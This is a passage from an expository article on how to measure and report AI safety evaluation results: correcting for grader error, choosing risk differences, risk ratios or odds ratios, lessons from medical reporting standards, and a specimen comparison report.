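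AILuminate grades a system by the ratio of its violation rate to a reference rate. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the grader probably reports too many violations, but argue that measurements of the reference systems have "the same bias, substantially mitigating this effect's impact on grades". Division would cancel the bias if it multiplied both rates by the same factor. But Ghosh and colleagues designed the grader to miss as few violations as possible, accepting a high false-flag rate. False flags add to both rates, so division doesn't cancel them.

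With the error rates in the table and a reference system that truly fails 0.1% of the time, a system that fails five times as often would have an observed ratio of 1.33 and get Good when it should get Poor. It would have to fail about 25 times as often as the reference to get Poor. A system that never failed would also get only Good, because the grader would flag 1% of its responses, for a ratio of 0.92.

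The argument holds better when the reference fails often. If its true failure rate were 10%, a true ratio of 5 would appear as 4.6, which is still Poor. The argument also holds for systems about as safe as the reference, since a true ratio of 1 stays at 1. So shared bias has little effect on grades near the middle of the scale, but it can hide large differences when failures are rare, which is when detecting them matters most in a safety benchmark.

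For the later jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues make the weaker claim that comparison with a reference should remove part of the grader's error, which "may not cancel uniformly". On responses that people had also labelled, their grader missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of safe responses. These error rates can't hold on the benchmark itself, because the reported violation rate would then be at least 37.9%, even if every response were safe. The reported rates were 11.08% without a jailbreak and 18.65% with one. The labelled responses were probably harder to grade than most of those in the benchmark.

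### When the grader errs differently on each model

The calculations above assume that the grader has the same error rates on both models. Equal accuracy on both isn't enough. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each truly fail half the time. The grader is right about 80% of each system's responses, but the observed failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the grader's TPR and FPR are 0.76 and 0.16 for the first system and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. The observed risk difference is then 14 points, the risk ratio 1.3 and the odds ratio 1.8, although the true values are 0, 1 and 1.

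In one reported case, two graders often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. Even a small difference in grading error between models matters when failures are rare. If two models each fail 0.1% of the time, and the grader flags 1% of one model's safe responses and 2% of the other's, the second seems to fail almost twice as often. The risk difference is also wrong, by about 1 point, because subtraction removes only the error that the models share.

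### Correcting for the grader

If evaluators know the error rates, they can reverse the formula:

p = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders, estimating their error rates from responses that people have also labelled. The paper's confidence interval includes the uncertainty from both the test and the labels. Its calculation adds one correct and one incorrect judgement to each set of labels so that the interval isn't too narrow when samples are small. In one example, where the grader correctly judges 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 labels, even if the test is unlimited in size.

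Rare failures require far more labelled safe responses. In the example with true rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, if the evaluator estimates the FPR as 0.8% instead of 1%, the corrected rates are 0.32% and 0.72%. The risk ratio is then 2.2 instead of 5, though the risk difference is still 0.4 percentage points. An estimate of 1.1% would make the baseline's corrected rate negative. Estimating the FPR with a standard error of 0.05 points would take about 40,000 labelled safe responses. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a case where one of the grader's error rates was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

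People can save work by checking only the responses that the grader flags. With 10,000 prompts per model, that means about 109 responses from the baseline and 145 from the new model. If the human checkers are accurate, they will confirm about 9 and 45 failures, which restores the risk ratio of 5. They won't find the failures that the grader missed, but those don't affect the ratio if the grader misses the same share of failures for both models.

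*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) distinguishes methods that estimate the grader's TPR and FPR from methods that don't, such as prediction-powered inference. PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, starts from the failure rate among human-labelled responses. It then adjusts that rate by a multiple of the difference between the grader's failure rates on the full test and on the labelled sample. When the grader is poor, the multiple shrinks toward zero and the estimate relies on the human labels.

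Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction works even when the labelled responses differ from those in the test, provided the grader's mistakes depend only on whether a response is correct. That condition can fail when evaluators label one model's responses and reuse the error rates for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions, where one model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than the other. The AI grader's raw results put the better model 12.7 points behind. Correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, because dividing by a small TPR − FPR magnified the grader's unequal treatment of the two models. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction right but estimated the gap at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true value. Labelling responses from both models is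 therefore necessary for a trustworthy comparison, but it isn't sufficient when the grader is very poor.

Some evaluators only need to show that a failure rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit α into the rate the grader would report at that limit, FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α, and then lower it to allow for sampling error and uncertainty about the grader. With the error rates used above, a limit of 1% becomes 1.89% before this allowance. In their experiments, uncertainty about the grader made every practical method less able to certify safe models than a test in which the grader's error rates were known exactly.

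## What an evaluation report should state

A report comparing two models should give each model's failure rate, compare the rates in both absolute and relative terms, and state the prompt mix used for the overall figures. Most of the evidence for this advice comes from medicine, where researchers have tested how people react to the same result in different formats.

### How readers react to absolute and relative figures

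*Measured enthusiasm* (Naylor, Chen and Strauss, 1992) reports an early experiment that randomly gave 100 doctors at Toronto teaching hospitals one of two questionnaires about a heart drug trial, with results stated as either relative or absolute reductions in risk. The doctors who saw relative reductions rated the treatment as more effective, but by no more than 0.6 points on an 11-point scale. When the doctors read that 77 people had to take a drug for five years to prevent one heart attack, their ratings were about 2 points lower than when the same result was stated as a reduction in risk.

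Later reviews found the same tendency. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (2011) covers 35 studies. On average, people perceived relative reductions as larger than absolute ones by 0.41 standard deviations and found them more persuasive by 0.66, but understood the two formats about equally well. None of the studies measured what people then did. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 100 studies in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* and also found that relative differences influenced people more.

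A relative figure also leaves readers to guess the rates behind it. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues tested this in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (2026), using a real BBC news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some readers read that eating mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%, and others that it lowered the risk from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. The median guesses of readers given only the 50% were very close, at 17 and 9 in 100, but individual guesses were often far off, with a median error of 11 points for the higher risk and 6 for the lower. Readers given the absolute risks only had to remember them, and their median error was zero. They found the story just as interesting and easy to understand as the other group did.

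The guesses were probably accurate on average because people have some idea of how common cognitive decline is. Four-fifths of the participants also had a degree. Few people know how often a chatbot fails under a jailbreak, so guesses about an AI evaluation would probably be less accurate.

Absolute figures don't guarantee understanding either. In *Randomized trial of dentists’ understanding*, Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024) gave 101 dentists a scenario in which 4 in 100 untreated patients would lose several teeth. One treatment lowered this to 3 and another to 2. The dentists had to say how many patients in 100 would avoid losing teeth because of each treatment, so the correct answers were 1 and 2. Only 31% of those who saw absolute numbers got both right, compared with 25% of those who saw relative reductions. A common mistake with absolute numbers was to answer 97 and 98, counting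 everyone who kept their teeth.

These dentists had the right numbers but didn't subtract them correctly. An evaluation report should therefore state the difference, such as "28 more failures per 1,000 prompts", next to the two failure rates.

### Odds ratios mistaken for risk ratios

Even researchers often read odds ratios as risk ratios. *What's the Risk* (George, Stead and Ganti, 2020) cites reviews that found this mistake in 26% of 151 obstetrics and gynaecology studies and 23% of 62 obesity studies. In a survey described in *Understanding of Statistical Terms Routinely Used in Meta-Analyses*, researchers answered 48% of questions about simple effect estimates incorrectly.

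Reading an odds ratio as a risk ratio is harmless when failures are rare, but the error can be large when they are common. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* discusses a study of subsidised malaria tests in which the odds ratio was 2.7 and the risk ratio was 1.45. A reader who confused the two would think the subsidy nearly tripled testing, when it increased testing by 45%. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) examined 193 trials with a yes-or-no main outcome in five leading medical journals. Only 24 trials reported an odds ratio for that outcome, and in five of these it differed from the risk ratio by more than 100%.

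Readers often misread odds ratios even when the report words them correctly. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* warns that journalists and other readers tend to interpret "2.7 times the odds" as "2.7 times as likely". *Hidden*, a paper on unclear research reporting, describes a well-known 1999 case in which the *New York Times* and other outlets wrote that Black and female patients were "40 percent less likely" to get a referral for heart tests. An odds ratio of 0.6 could easily lead to such a claim. But if doctors refer 90% of one group, an odds ratio of 0.6 means they refer 84% of the other, which is only 6% less often. The safest remedy is to print the two rates beside any odds ratio.

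### Reporting standards in medicine

CONSORT, updated in 2025, is the main standard for reporting randomised trials. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends that researchers report both an absolute and a relative effect for yes-or-no outcomes, with confidence intervals, because neither alone fully describes the effect. It also recommends reporting the result in each group and the number of people in each analysis.

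An example in *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the 2010 standard, gives all of this in one sentence. In a trial of two kinds of stomach drug, 2,459 of 13,415 patients (18.3%) died in one group and 2,333 of 13,356 (17.5%) in the other. The risk ratio was 1.05 (95% interval 1.00 to 1.10) and the risk difference was 0.93 percentage points (−0.01 to 1.88).

Counts let readers calculate other measures when a report chooses a less helpful one. One sample table in the 2025 guidance gives adjusted odds ratios but no risk ratios or risk differences. In one row, 43 of 139 patients had lasting pain after usual care, compared with 22 of 135 who did exercises, and the adjusted odds ratio is 2.41. From the counts, a reader can calculate an unadjusted risk ratio of 1.9 and a risk difference of about 15 percentage points.

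Many researchers don't follow the standard. Hall, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, cite reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trials reported both kinds of effect. They suggest this is partly because adjusted odds ratios come directly from a logistic regression, while adjusted risk ratios and differences take more work. That reason is weak for an AI evaluator who has run both models on the same prompts and can count the failures.

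*Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration, distinguishes between conditional and marginal effects. According to Schnuerch and colleagues, the guidance treats conditional effects mainly as supporting or exploratory results. One reason to prefer marginal effects is that a conditional effect from a regression depends on the regression being correct.

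AI evaluators could follow the same rule for odds ratios from mixed models and report an overall comparison first. But they shouldn't treat category failure rates as secondary, because these rates come from simple counts and a failure in one category may matter far more than the average.

### Current practice in AI evaluation

Guidance for AI evaluation is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 CAISI released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, which describes voluntary practices for testing language models on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, calls the practices preliminary. One of the draft's three main sections covers analysing and reporting results, but the announcement doesn't recommend a measure for comparing models.

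Some of the evaluations discussed earlier, such as NIST's hijacking comparison and the AILuminate results page, omit the failure rates behind their results. The ChatGPT study by Encarnación and colleagues comes closest to the medical standard. They sampled 29 questions from each of SafetyBench's seven categories and 18 from each of the 11 categories of BBQ, a test of social bias, so the prompt mix is clear. They report accuracy in percentages and odds ratios with intervals, but a reader who skips the methods section could easily mistake the odds ratios for overall comparisons. They exclude refusals from the accuracy figures and report them separately, so the mix of scored prompts may differ slightly between the two versions of ChatGPT.

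None of these evaluations comes from the developer of the model under test, so they aren't evidence of what developers put in their own safety reports.

### Choosing a measure for a decision

A company deciding whether to switch models usually wants to know how many extra failures to expect. To calculate this, it needs the risk difference in each category and the share of its own requests that falls in each. In the second example from the section on standardisation, the baseline fails on 2% of low-risk prompts and 40% of high-risk ones, and the new model fails on 4% and 50%. If 99% of the company's requests are low-risk, the overall risk difference is 2.08 percentage points, or 20,800 extra failures per million requests. If the report gave only the 6-point difference for an equal mix, the company would expect 60,000.

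This forecast assumes that the risk differences would be the same in the company's traffic. In medicine, the usual advice is instead to apply an appropriate relative effect to the patient's own baseline risk, as *Relative risk reduction is not enough* (2026) recommends. Suppose the company finds that the baseline model fails on only 1% of its low-risk requests and 20% of its high-risk ones. Risk ratios of 2 and 1.25 would then predict 10,400 extra failures per million, half the first forecast. Which forecast is better depends on how the new model came to differ from the baseline, so the company should test both models on a sample of its own requests if it can.

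A developer who has added a safety filter will want to know what share of failures it prevents. One minus the risk ratio gives that share only if the filter causes no new failures. If the model fails on 100 prompts without the filter and 80 with it, the risk ratio is 0.8, but the filter might have prevented 20 failures and caused none, or prevented 50 and caused 30. Reporting how many prompts the model fails on only without the filter, and how many only with it, distinguishes these cases at least roughly, since some responses change by chance between runs.

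Conditional odds ratios are useful to analysts who model the difficulty of individual prompts, especially when different models have answered different subsets of a benchmark. A report that uses them should list the regression terms and the estimated spread of prompt difficulty, which readers need to convert the odds ratios into an overall comparison.

### A specimen report

The sample write-up below reuses the second example. In it, both models are assumed to have answered the same 1,000 prompts in each category, and the counts of shared failures are invented.

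> Both models answered the same 2,000 prompts once each, with no missing responses. An AI grader flagged possible failures, and people checked every response it flagged. The overall figures give low-risk prompts a weight of 90% and high-risk prompts 10%, to match their shares of customer traffic. We chose these weights, and the risk difference as our main measure, before running the test. With this prompt mix, the new model fails on 86 of every 1,000 prompts and the baseline on 58. That is 28 more failures per 1,000 prompts (95% interval 18 to 38), or 1.48 times as many (1.30 to 1.70).

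| | Low-risk prompts | High-risk prompts | Overall (90/10 mix) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model's failures | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 5.8% |
| New model's failures | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 8.6% |
| Prompts that only the baseline failed | 5 | 50 | |
| Prompts that only the new model failed | 25 | 150 | |
| Risk difference (95% interval) | 2 points (0.9 to 3.1) | 10 points (7.3 to 12.7) | 2.8 points (1.8 to 3.8) |
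| Risk ratio (95% interval) | 2 (1.37 to 2.92) | 1.25 (1.17 to 1.33) | 1.48 (1.30 to 1.70) |

> The odds ratio calculated from the overall failure rates is 1.53 (1.32 to 1.77). The odds ratio for a given prompt is 3.2 (2.4 to 4.3), estimated from the 230 prompts on which the models' results differed and not weighted to the 90/10 mix.

The stated weights matter because anyone who added up the failures without them would get 420 and 540 out of 2,000, for a risk ratio of 1.29. The labels on the odds ratios matter even more, because a reader who saw an unlabeled 3.2 could think the new model fails about three times as often, when the risk ratio is 1.48 overall and at most 2 in either category.

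The intervals account for both models having answered the same prompts, and readers can check them because the table shows how often only one model failed. The intervals cover only sampling error, so a full report would also estimate how many failures the grader misses.

The example leaves out the number of prompts per extra failure, which is about 36. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* suggests that the medical equivalent, the number needed to treat, can be helpful, but Cochrane found that people understood it less well than absolute or relative reductions.

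### Naming the main measure in advance

A report with several measures gives people more figures to choose from. Using the specimen, the new model's developer could correctly announce that the failure rate rose by "less than 3 percentage points", while a critic could correctly say that failures on low-risk prompts had doubled. Something similar happens in medicine, where 6.8% of the reviews examined in *Systematic reviews experience major limitations in reporting absolute effects* gave absolute effects only for beneficial outcomes. This can make a treatment's benefits and harms hard to compare.

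It is better for evaluators to publish several measures and name the main one before seeing the results. If they reported only one, they could still choose whichever looked best. Medical standards have similar requirements. Schnuerch and colleagues explain that under ICH E9(R1), an international guideline on trial statistics, researchers must specify the summary measure before choosing how to estimate it. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 expanded checklist*, also ask researchers to list any changes to the plan and to separate planned analyses from those added later.

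The plan for an AI evaluation should fix the measure, the categories, the prompt mix, the definition of a failure and the treatment of missing responses, since changing any of these can change the result. The measure also needs careful wording. Farmer and colleagues asked some readers how much mushrooms had reduced the risk, but the question was ambiguous because a fall from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100 is a reduction of 53%, or of 10 percentage points. They had noticed this beforehand and left the question out of their planned analysis.

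The standardised risk difference is a good default for the main measure because it is defined even when the baseline never fails, and because the evaluator chooses its weights. But it can make a serious change look trivial when failures are rare. Evaluators who expect rare but severe failures in a category, such as weapons, should name the risk ratio for that category as a second main result and use enough prompts to estimate it.

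Naming a measure in advance has limits, because a developer may already know from internal tests which measure will look best, and its press office can still quote another one. But if the developer publishes a dated plan, outsiders can see when the headline figure isn't the planned one. Developers also have little reason to omit the failure rates from a press release, since the BBC readers found the story with absolute risks just as interesting.
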